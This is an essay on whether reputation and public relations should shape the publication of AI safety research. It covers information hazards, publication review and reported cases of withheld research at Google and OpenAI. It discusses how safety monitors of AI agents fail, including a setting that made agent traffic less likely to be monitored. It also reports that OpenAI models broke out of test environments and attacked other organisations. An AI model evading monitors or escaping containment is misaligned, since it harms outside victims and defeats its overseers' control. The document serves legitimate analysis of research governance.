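# Should reputation and public relations govern the publication of AI safety research?

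## What is being decided when safety research is published?

AI safety research examines whether AI systems behave as intended and what harm they may do. It includes tests of finished systems, proposed safeguards and studies of effects on society. Universities, nonprofit institutes and independent researchers do some of it. Frontier companies, which develop the most capable models, do much of the rest, so the people who find a fault in a product often work for the company that sells it. They may report the fault in a conference paper, a company document or a post on a public forum, or they may tell nobody outside the company.

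In a hypothetical case, a company runs AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision. A monitoring tool reads what the agents do and flags harmful actions for a person to check. The company's researchers learn that the tool misses 12% of harmful actions, and the engineers need three months to fix it. If the agents take 100 harmful actions a month, 36 will go unnoticed in that time. The researchers have written a paper about the flaw and want to publish it.

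This example is realistic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, uses almost the same one, in which a monitor the company has publicly vouched for fails to detect unauthorised agent activity. It also describes a real flaw that the nonprofit evaluator METR found at Anthropic. Changing a single setting caused the company's software to misclassify traffic from its own agents, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored at all.

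### Four kinds of reason for withholding

The simplest reason to hold the paper back is that it may not be good enough. Researchers cannot count harmful actions that nobody noticed, so they would normally plant some of their own and see how many the tool catches. If they planted 50 and the tool missed 6, the miss rate would be 12%, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 24%. With 600 misses in 5,000 trials, the interval would narrow to between 11% and 13%. A critic could still object that planted actions look different from real ones. More work can settle these doubts about technical merit, meaning how sound, new and useful the work is to people trying to solve the problem. Readers outside the company may have to rely on the researchers' word alone. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers and found none that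 cited an independent check of its central claim, though he judged the papers alone and ten is a small sample.

A different worry is that the paper is right and someone will use it to do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave this worry its usual name. An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The size of the hazard depends on what the paper contains. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, distinguish between releasing software that anyone can misuse directly, releasing detailed data that a moderately skilled person can turn to harm, and merely drawing attention to a possibility. A script that disguises harmful actions so that the monitoring tool passes them would belong to the first group, and a list of the missed actions to the second. An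 attacker would learn little from the 12% figure alone except that the tool is worth probing. METR's discovery at Anthropic shows why the detail matters. METR called that flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems, and a published description would have supplied that knowledge.

A company may also withhold safety research to keep information from rivals rather than attackers. To explain why the tool fails, the researchers have to explain how it works and perhaps what the company uses its agents for. Safety work can also have commercial value, because some techniques that make a system safer make it more capable too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists this commercial value among the reasons companies may leave such research unpublished, along with national security and the tedium of writing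 a paper.

Publication can also affect reputation, meaning what others believe about how well a person, organisation or field keeps to known standards. (Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, distinguishes this from PR, which means managing an audience's reactions whatever the truth; a company's reasons will often mix the two.) The company may have told its customers that the monitoring works, and the paper would show that it works less well than they supposed. The company may also fear lawsuits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* groups reputational risk with legal risk and treats intellectual property separately. This seems right, because a rival can learn from a favourable paper as easily as from an unfavourable one, whereas embarrassment and liability come mostly with bad news. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026)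 also observed that companies without legal protection may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone else judge the risk.

The term "information hazard" does not always distinguish between these reasons. Bostrom, who coined it, made his typology deliberately broad and included an "intellectual property hazard" and an "embarrassment hazard". A company that withheld the monitoring paper purely to avoid bad headlines could therefore cite an information hazard and be using the term as he did. Writers on AI publication mostly use the term more narrowly, for material that would make misuse easier, and only this narrower meaning separates a danger to the public from a danger to the company.

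Imagining that the result had been flattering helps separate embarrassment from some other reasons for withholding it, but not from hazard when the finding is a fault. If the tool had missed only 0.1% of harmful actions, a sample that was too small would still be too small, and the paper would still reveal the tool's design. The embarrassment would be gone, but so would much of the hazard, because a smaller flaw is less useful to an attacker. Hazard and embarrassment tend to grow together in such cases, and the repair date is a better way to separate them. After three months the flaw has been fixed and most of the hazard is gone (some remains if other companies run similar tools), but the embarrassment is still there. A company can therefore reasonably cite misuse in the first month, but it needs another reason if it is still withholding the paper a year later.

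### One refusal, several reasons

All four concerns may come up at the same meeting inside the company. A senior scientist wants more trials, the security team fears an attack before the flaw is fixed, a product manager does not want competitors to read about the design, and the communications office worries about how the number will look. Any one of these concerns alone might not have stopped the paper. The researchers are told "not yet", and the public does not find out because nobody announces that a paper exists and will not appear.

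This makes the companies' research hard to study from outside. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. None was about controlling AI systems that might not share their developers' aims, which is roughly the category a paper on the monitoring tool would fall into. An empty category could mean that nobody had done the work, or that the companies had done it and not published it. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that their method could not detect unpublished research, so they also considered the companies' incentives to make up for some of what the count missed.

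Even a published document may not show what is missing from it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies could redact any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that it left some redactions of interesting supporting details unmarked. Readers sometimes learn more. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts in the comments, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that they had changed neither the conclusions nor the tone. He didn't explain why OpenAI wanted the cuts, and readers have to take his word that the conclusions were unaffected.

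### Whose reputation, and how much say

"Reputation" can mean the author's, the employer's or the field's, and a single paper can help one while harming another. The researcher who measured the 12% may gain by publishing, since a careful negative result is evidence of skill and honesty, but may lose if the measurement turns out to be sloppy. The immediate effect on the company is probably bad. Delaney and colleagues expect a good name for safety to help a company attract talent and customers, and the paper could damage that name. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* holds that a company can also gain standing by submitting to credible scrutiny and showing how it responds. For the field, a string of weak or alarmist papers could lead outsiders to ignore the next one. Bostrom describes a related danger, that able researchers may avoid a subject because it attracts cranks. An important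 area can then go unstudied because people are protecting their own names. A manager who says that the monitoring paper "would damage AI safety" may mean any of these reputations, and it is easy to present the employer's interest as the field's.

Reputation could "govern" the decision in three ways. In the strongest sense, the company will not publish an embarrassing figure, however sound the work and however useful to others. Reputation may instead be one consideration among several, so that embarrassment counts against the paper but a large enough benefit to other companies' safety can outweigh it. Or it may affect only wording and timing, after the company has decided on other grounds to publish. The communications office then chooses between "catches 88%" and "misses 12%" and picks the day.

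Delaying or editing a paper is often harmless. But a delay that nobody has to end works as a veto, and so does an edit that removes the number. If the company reports only that the tool "has room for improvement", it has withheld the finding.

### Between full release and silence

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse, and the debate that followed tended to treat publication as a yes-or-no choice. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) argued in response that a release involves at least three separate choices: what to release, when, and to whom. The paper was concerned with research that gives people new capabilities, such as faking a voice, but these distinctions apply reasonably well to safety findings too.

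| Choice | Applied to the monitoring finding | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Publish everything once the repair is in place | Misuse during the three months |
| Partial release | Publish the 12% and the test method; keep back the list of missed actions | Misuse, and loss of trade secrets |
| Limited audience | Give the full paper to outside testers and to customers who rely on the tool | Misuse and publicity, while some outsiders can still check the work |
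| No press campaign | Put the paper online without announcing it | Attention, from attackers and reporters alike |

Delaying publication is common in computer security. *Computer science's public safety question*, a 2018 Axios article on whether computer scientists should suppress dangerous results, describes the custom. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in software generally tells the developers first and goes public after they have had time to repair it. The monitoring case differs in an important way. Usually the finder and the developer are different people, and the finder can publish if the repair takes too long. Here the same company found the fault, is responsible for repairing it and controls the paper, so nobody outside is keeping track of the delay. Ovadya and Whittlestone list several ways to limit a delay, including a fixed date, a review every two months or so, and release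 after some outside event, such as another group publishing the same result. Delay also means that other companies with similar tools will spend the three months not knowing that they should test them.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) is a recent example of partial release. It measures how far people can sway AI search tools through what they post online, but withholds the templates for producing the posts. The justification is that manipulators can already buy the know-how, while defenders need the figures to decide what to fix first. A similar argument would support releasing the 12% without the list.

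Companies also already share some work with a limited audience. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR says that Anthropic gave it the unredacted version. This gives the public an outside opinion on material it cannot read. That opinion is useful, but how useful depends on what the reviewer is free to say.

Publishing without a press campaign is the least visible of these choices. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that researchers have always promoted some papers more than others, often for practical or commercial reasons. Quiet publication can be a sincere precaution, since wide coverage may alert people who would not otherwise have thought of an attack. But a company would also publish quietly if it hoped nobody would read the result.

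The company could combine these choices by publishing the 12% figure now without fanfare, letting outside testers see the missed actions, and releasing the list when the repair is finished. That would address most of the worry about misuse and a fair part of the worry about trade secrets. It would do very little to reduce the company's embarrassment, so if the company rejects the plan, embarrassment becomes a more likely explanation.

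### Who decides

At a company, researchers can propose publishing their work, but the employer decides whether to release it. In a process called publication review, the organisation approves, changes, delays or refuses the release of research. The review may involve managers, lawyers, security staff and the communications office. Companies say little about how it works. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote a 2019 statement in which Google said that it reviewed research for potential abuse before making it available, and named the scale of benefit and harm, the uniqueness of the work and the options for mitigation as key factors. The list did not include reputation, but it was not presented as complete.

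A company also doesn't need anyone else's consent to publish, because it can put a report on its own website without peer review. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that companies nonetheless send their most significant technical work to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, because review there confers a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks. This gives reviewers some power over how well a company supports the claims it submits, but none over the monitoring paper if the company withholds it.

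University researchers usually decide when and where to submit a paper, and the journal or conference decides whether to accept it. Ethics boards mainly protect human subjects and review studies before they begin, so they seldom decide whether findings should be published. Openness is the default in computer science, and a university has no monitoring product to defend. But researchers have less freedom when they depend on a company's money or on access to its unreleased models, because the contract may give the company a right to see the paper before it is published.

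A nonprofit that studies companies from the inside has to negotiate for the same freedom. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings. METR had somewhat more freedom with the *Frontier Risk Report*. Companies could still redact material or withdraw partway through, but METR sent them the draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for approval, and made only minor edits in response. If METR had found the 12% on those terms, the company could have redacted non-public details or left the project early, but it could not have waited to see the draft and then blocked publication.

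On an open forum such as LessWrong, where a good deal of safety research first appears, the author decides whether to publish, and criticism comes afterwards in votes and comments. Moderators can remove a post, but the forum doesn't require approval from an employer or a referee. The monitoring finding could be posted within minutes, but only by someone who has seen it and is free to share it. The people who have seen it are employees, and their confidentiality agreements apply on a forum too.

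## Have AI companies held back research because it made them look bad?

Since 2020, employees of Google and OpenAI have repeatedly said that their employers held back or softened research partly because of how it would look. The evidence is strongest for Google in 2020, because reporters obtained written instructions to authors. Later accounts rest mostly on anonymous sources, and in several of them, keeping secrets from competitors explains the decision at least as well as avoiding embarrassment.

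Most of the disputed work concerned AI's effects on society, such as energy use, bias and lost jobs. Of the papers that companies reportedly blocked, only a Google DeepMind study of flaws in ChatGPT clearly dealt with safety in the narrow sense of whether a system behaves as intended.

### Google in 2020

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and several others. The paper was about large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. It argued that training ever larger models consumed a lot of energy and that the models picked up prejudice from the web. It also warned that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding. Google was building such models and already used one in its search engine.

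Google's reviewers cleared the paper for submission to a conference, but in November the company told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says the company fired her.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in a message to staff. He said that the authors had sent the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that it omitted recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Both are ordinary objections, and the second concerns technical merit. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said publicly that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality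 of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held this paper to a stricter standard than others. Its subject was probably the reason, but the exchange does not establish whether the managers feared bad publicity or thought the paper unfair. The paper passed the conference's peer review and appeared in March 2021, so Google did not keep the argument from the public.

Better evidence came in December 2020, when Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported on internal Google documents. That year, Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or the sorting of people by race or political affiliation. Google told staff on an internal page that apparently harmless projects could raise reputational issues, as well as ethical, regulatory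 and legal ones. In at least three cases, according to Reuters, Google had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. When researchers wrote a paper on recommendation systems, which choose what a user sees next, a senior manager told them to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The researchers then removed all references to Google's products.

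The instruction about tone comes closer to proof than anything in the later cases, because a manager wrote it down and it had nothing to do with whether the paper was correct. The paper was edited rather than blocked, and readers could still learn from it that recommendation systems can cause harm. But the edit removed the important fact that the authors had Google's own products in mind. Google's research managers later promised staff that they would change the review procedure, according to a meeting recording that Reuters reported on in February 2021.

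### Google DeepMind in 2025

Google merged its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind in 2023, and by 2025 its Gemini models were competing directly with OpenAI's. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the aim was to protect the company's lead. The new rules included a six-month embargo on research related to Google's strategic AI priorities, according to a summary quoted in a personal blog post, bingelt's *Google DeepMind slows down publication of machine learning & AI research* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind refused some papers, delayed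 others, and objected to papers that revealed secrets about Gemini.

Most of this is about competition and has little to do with embarrassment. A better way of training a model would help OpenAI whether or not the paper describing it made Google look good, and a six-month embargo gives Google a useful head start when companies release new models several times a year. The embargo might also make an unflattering result less damaging, since Google would probably have replaced the version of Gemini that the researchers tested by the time the paper came out. But nothing in these accounts suggests that Google introduced the embargo for that purpose. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the changes were meant to help researchers who had wasted time on papers the company would never approve, and that DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year.

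Image matters more in another part of the report. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. Trade secrecy does not explain this very well, because Google sells access to Gemini, so OpenAI can run a comparison itself and learns little from reading one. But customers and investors might take such a result more seriously if it came from Google. The company would then lose business because of what people believed about its product, which makes reputation and competition hard to separate.

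The paper on ChatGPT's vulnerabilities is the case closest to safety in the narrow sense. One current employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had blocked it because publishing it might look like a hostile tit-for-tat. That is a worry about public reaction, though the paper would have embarrassed OpenAI, not Google. The person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it routinely publishes them under a responsible disclosure policy, which involves warning the developer first.

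DeepMind researchers had published such a paper before. In November 2023, they and several university colleagues described an attack that made ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data. They had told OpenAI about it in August and waited 90 days before publishing. So the disclosure policy existed, though it can explain only a delay, and DeepMind did not always refuse to publish on a rival's flaws. It may have become more cautious after 2023, or the later paper may have differed in some way that mattered. The word of a single unnamed employee is weak evidence.

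### OpenAI's policy and economics researchers, 2023 to 2025

The first reported dispute at OpenAI was over a published paper. After the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, it emerged that he had earlier rebuked board member Helen Toner for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company (Fortune, 2024). Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre, and OpenAI had no power to approve or refuse the paper. The episode suggests that criticism in a research paper could anger OpenAI's chief executive, but it is much weaker evidence of how OpenAI treated papers by its own staff.

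Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research and later its work on preparing for very capable AI, had to go through the company's review. When he left in October 2024, he wrote in a public post that OpenAI had become so prominent, with so many people reviewing its outputs from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* quotes his remark that the constraints had "become too much". Brundage spoke under his own name and knew the process well, having helped to write versions of the company's publication policies. He also wrote that some constraints were reasonable for a company. He named no paper that OpenAI had refused and did not accuse it of hiding bad results. A prominent company is more likely to get bad press for a careless sentence, but it also attracts lawsuits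 and regulators, and his description would fit a review meant to guard against any of these.

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, including the jobs it might replace. The economist Tom Cunningham had left the company's economic research team that September. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). WIRED's sources said at least one other team member had left. Some said OpenAI now preferred favourable findings, such as its estimate that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

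Some retellings go further than the evidence. Landymore's headline, *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, attributes an accusation of concealment to Cunningham himself. The words eWeek attributes to him concern the team's purpose, and a team can drift towards advocacy through its choice of questions without suppressing a result. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a finished study that OpenAI refused to release. Cunningham, who now works at METR, was well placed to judge the team's direction, and his message carries some weight because he wrote it for colleagues who could have contradicted him. But reporters learned of the message from people who had seen it, and it records his interpretation rather than any decision.

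OpenAI's internal reply is more revealing than its public one. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff on Slack that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. But he said OpenAI was "not just a research institution". It was also the leading company putting AI into the world, he wrote, so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". According to WIRED, he argued that OpenAI should build solutions as well as point out problems.

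Kwon's message can be read as a call for more responsibility, since a company that finds its product is destroying jobs should do something about it, and a paper alone does nothing. But that is no reason to delay the paper while the company works on a remedy, especially when governments and other firms might find remedies of their own. Kwon also appeals to what other people think OpenAI should do, with the phrase "we are expected." Kwon did not say in the quoted passage that any research was wrong or dangerous to release. WIRED saw the message itself, so there is little doubt about the wording, but it is unclear whether Kwon was describing a rule that managers applied to particular papers.

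OpenAI denied suppressing anything. Its spokesperson Rob Friedlander said that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Aaron Chatterji as its first chief economist, and that the team rigorously studied both benefits and disruptions. The complaint, however, was about which findings were released, which the size of the team does not settle. According to Gizmodo, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who made his name managing political crises. The economists measuring OpenAI's effects on employment therefore worked under an executive responsible for its relations with governments. This arrangement gives a motive for favouring good news, but it does not show that anyone did so.

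A lack of resources may also have held back some research. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times article republished in The Irish Times, places Cunningham among several senior people who left as OpenAI moved resources towards ChatGPT. Researchers there had to apply to top executives for computing power, and those who did not work on language models often got too little or none. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, denied that OpenAI had turned away from long-term research and said it still took up most of the company's computing power and investment. His reply did not address publication, and a company can fund a great deal of research while being selective about what it releases. But if OpenAI was short of people and computers for work outside its main product, some unwelcome studies could have stalled without anyone objecting to their findings.

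### The studies reportedly dropped at OpenAI in 2026

On April 30, 2026 the New York Times published an essay by the journalist Jasmine Sun, *The A.I. Fear Keeping Silicon Valley Up at Night*, about the industry's private worries over jobs. It contained the most detailed accusation so far. Kyle Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, a commentary that appeared three days later, sets out the claim. Several unnamed people told Sun that Lehane had killed or sidelined research projects on five subjects:

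- the environmental effects of AI
- the difference between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- the difference between urban and rural use
- how ChatGPT steers users' decisions about their careers
- long-run economic forecasting

All five concern AI's effects on society, though the careers study also comes close to safety in the narrow sense. Researchers would have had to examine the model's answers to people who ask which job or degree to choose. If those answers steered people in a direction the developers had not intended, that would be a fault in the system's behaviour.

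Lehane told Sun on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Saunders notes that Lehane did not deny giving some kinds of research lower priority, and instead presented the choice as a preference about method. Sun's unnamed sources described a different rule, under which OpenAI would not release anything about a problem until it had a solution. Although this rule resembles what Kwon had told staff the year before, Sun did not give the sources' names or positions.

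Lehane's comparison fits some of the five subjects better than others. Saunders concedes that long-run forecasts about a technology only a few years old may be premature. An executive could drop that project on technical merit, because the results would not mean much. The same defence is weaker for the studies of environmental impact and of urban and rural use, because measuring electricity consumption or counting users by county is highly applied research. OpenAI also has records that outsiders lack. Saunders points out that state legislators were then using utility filings and consultants' projections to set rules for data centres, because they lacked the companies' own figures.

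In September 2025 OpenAI had published findings on the gender gap in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a paper by its economists, including Cunningham, and academic colleagues. The paper inferred gender from users' first names and reported that a large early gap between men and women had closed, which was good news for the company. If OpenAI later dropped a less welcome study of the same subject, that would be a clear example of selective publication, which means releasing results according to whether they are favourable. But Saunders does not say what the dropped study found, or whether it had got far enough to find anything. OpenAI may have thought that one paper on the subject was enough.

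It matters whether each of the five projects had produced results, because "killed" could describe either a finished report that an executive refused to release or a proposal that never received any staff. Saunders moves between these meanings. He writes that OpenAI "chose not to study" whether its model was worsening job losses, but also that Sun's reporting suggests the company had made long-run forecasts and kept them to itself. A company that cancels a study in its first week has no finding to hide, but it may still be avoiding one, particularly if it can guess the results. The public ends up equally uninformed, but that motive is harder to prove without an unfavourable result to point to.

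The accusation deserves to be taken seriously, but it isn't settled. Kantrowitz (2026), in *A Permanent AI-Driven Underclass*, describes a New York Times piece on the same theme, evidently Sun's, as opinion. Saunders says that Sun spent three months reporting it and quoted most of her sources by name, and that only the claim about the dropped studies relied on anonymous sources. Employees who describe internal decisions can lose their jobs, so the people who know most have good reason to stay anonymous, and their anonymity doesn't make the claim false. The claim is also broadly consistent with WIRED's report, although some of the same people may have spoken to both journalists, in which case the two reports would confirm each other less than they seem to.

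Saunders contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which has published some unfavourable studies of its own products. Anthropic's example at least shows that an AI company can release such work and stay in business. Saunders warns against concluding that Anthropic is more honest in general, because it is selective about other things and benefits from a reputation for candour.

### Disputes over safety in late 2026

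Later in 2026, arguments at OpenAI were more closely related to how its systems behaved, but they were not mainly about publishing papers. In September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to DT Next's republished version of the article, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company took all reports of security problems seriously.

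The emails became public only after the attacks, but they differ from a case of suppressed research because the employees were asking for better monitoring, not for permission to publish, and the executives' reported reason was the release schedule. Someone who cares only about speed can ignore a warning without considering how it would look. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all since disclosed security incidents involving their models, which cannot have helped their image. But such incidents are hard to keep secret because they have victims outside the company, whereas nobody outside would notice if an internal study disappeared.

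*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times republished, says that OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. This case is a closer match because the findings were about safety in the narrow sense and a named organisation reported the redactions. The reason for them is still uncertain. OpenAI closely guards the internal design of its models, and Anthropic, in its own arrangement with METR, also tells staff not to share such information because it might leak. OpenAI may have been protecting its models' design or removing an embarrassing failure, and readers can't tell which without seeing the redacted passages.

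The same article is mainly about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The dispute is over what the three told an outsider, not over a paper they wanted to publish.

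### What counts of publications show

All these cases became public because somebody talked, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk. Counting published papers avoids that bias. If companies systematically avoided unwelcome subjects, they might have published few papers on them.

Delaney and colleagues found their 80 papers by searching the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They also ran an automated search of a large archive of preprints, papers that authors post before peer review. A paper counted if one of the companies had published it on its site or employed its first author. They then read titles and abstracts, put each paper into a single category, and used a language model to check their choices. (Their first version had missed some relevant papers because of an error in their code, which they corrected.)

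The papers were concentrated in a few areas. Thirty-one, or 39%, dealt with better ways of using human feedback to train models, and another 19 dealt with explaining a model's internal workings. Nine tested models for dangerous abilities. Only one was about building small demonstrations of deception or other worrying behaviour to study it.

Embarrassment could help explain this pattern, since demonstrating that a model is deceptive can bring a company bad publicity. But usefulness also explains it. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful, so companies have a commercial reason to work on it. Some subjects are also safer to publish than others. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing work on a model's internal workings causes few problems, while some work on resisting attacks could teach attackers how to succeed. The survey also covered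 only technical work on large-scale misuse and accidents, so it would have missed most of the disputed research at OpenAI, such as a study of rural ChatGPT use, even if OpenAI had published it.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a larger count that includes more of those social effects. It compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities. It covered papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from January 2020 to March 2025. Most came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and the rest from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model classified 1,178 papers as concerning safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

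Strauss and colleagues report collecting 9,439 papers, but their breakdown lists 6,104 academic and 2,157 corporate papers, which total 8,261. The difference is 1,178, exactly the number of safety papers, so they may have counted those twice. This possible error does not affect their main comparisons, which use a different total. For those comparisons, they divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. That left 3,578 academic papers and 1,527 corporate ones.

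They then searched titles and abstracts for words about risks that arise once people are using a product. Only 4% of corporate papers matched, compared with 6% of academic ones. The percentages in this table are their figures divided by each group's total output.

| Subject | University papers | Share of university output | Company papers | Share of company output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
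| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

The companies published relatively little on medicine and misinformation. Relative to their output, though, they published about twice as much as the universities on factual and coding errors. These errors are among the best-known embarrassments of AI products, so if companies simply avoided embarrassing subjects, they would be expected to publish less on them than the universities. However, the search terms cover both papers reporting that a model makes things up and papers announcing a way to stop it, and companies have good reason to publish the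 second kind. The numbers are also small enough that four or five more company papers on persuasion would nearly double the companies' figure for that topic.

Universities have no chatbots to defend, yet only 6% of their papers touched on these risks, which also suggests that image is not the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues point to another likely reason, which is that outsiders can rarely see the companies' records of how people use their products. Companies also gave safety and reliability a slightly larger share of their papers than universities did, 16% against 12%. Strauss and colleagues still argue that the companies have economic and reputational reasons to play down problems with products already on sale. That is plausible, but it is an argument from incentives, and their counts don't measure whether anyone withheld a paper.

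Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that the number of published AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The fall is consistent with the Financial Times report, but they cite that report to explain it, so their explanation is not separate evidence for the report. They add that DeepMind had by then taken on building Gemini. A laboratory that moves its scientists from research to product development will publish less even if its reviewers approve every paper.

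### Why a count cannot give the reason

Suppose one company begins 10 studies of misinformation and publishes 8, dropping two because the data were poor. Another begins 40, finds that 32 make its product look bad, and publishes the remaining 8. Both companies have 8 papers in the count, and to tell them apart, an outsider would need to know how many studies each had begun, which neither survey could measure.

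Even if the second company had to admit that 32 studies were missing, it could still cite quality or trade secrets, or say that the staff had moved to another project. Some of the studies might also have been disclosed in system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's tests and known risks. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, and Delaney and colleagues counted only papers, so a company that reported a bad result only in a system card would appear in both surveys not to have published it.

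The surveys can still help to check claims about what a company publishes. Finding only two papers on a subject would cast doubt on a company's claim to publish widely on it, while finding thirty recent papers would raise questions about employees' claims that the company had stopped. Neither survey can be used this way for the five subjects reportedly dropped at OpenAI, because both end before the reported decisions. Strauss and colleagues also had no search terms for energy use, job losses or who uses a chatbot.

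To learn why a particular paper has not been published, an outsider would need the draft, the reviewers' comments and the date of each decision. Reuters had some of that material for Google in 2020, so it could quote a manager asking for a positive tone. For the later cases at DeepMind and OpenAI, the public has mostly had to choose between an employee's explanation and the company's.

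## Should reputation count at all in the decision?

Even if Google and OpenAI did hold back research because of how it would look, they may have had good reason to. Some people who work on AI safety think anyone deciding what to publish should weigh the likely reaction along with every other consequence. Others think this habit corrupts judgement, or that it deprives people of facts they need. They have argued mostly on internet forums, relying much more on reasoning and personal experience than on data.

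### The case for counting it

The argument for counting reputation goes roughly like this:

1. Safety researchers need funding, recruits and a hearing from policymakers if their work is to make AI safer.
2. A publication can cost them these things, and part of the loss falls on colleagues who had no say in it.
3. Authors answer for the effects they could have foreseen, including effects that come about through other people's reactions.
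4. Authors should therefore count the likely reaction when they decide whether to publish.

In *You should factor optics into EV calculations*, the pseudonymous writer freedomandutility (2022) made a general case for including optics, or how an action looks to other people, in expected value (EV) calculations. Expected value is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. The post was addressed to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, who were arguing over the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a historic English building, as a conference venue. Some of them had said that optics were too hard to predict, and too easy to reason about selfishly, to include in the calculation. The writer replied that almost everything the movement tries to estimate has the same problems, and that people should make a rough estimate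 and improve it. Leaving optics out amounts to estimating their effect at zero, which is probably wrong.

A commenter called Jason added that a conference does no good directly. Its organisers hope it will change what people think and do, so they can't take credit for the good reactions and dismiss the bad ones as unpredictable. The same applies to researchers who hope a safety paper will persuade a regulator. But an engineer at another company could use the finding that a monitoring tool misses 12% of harmful actions without having any opinion of the people who measured it, so less of that finding's value depends on how it is received.

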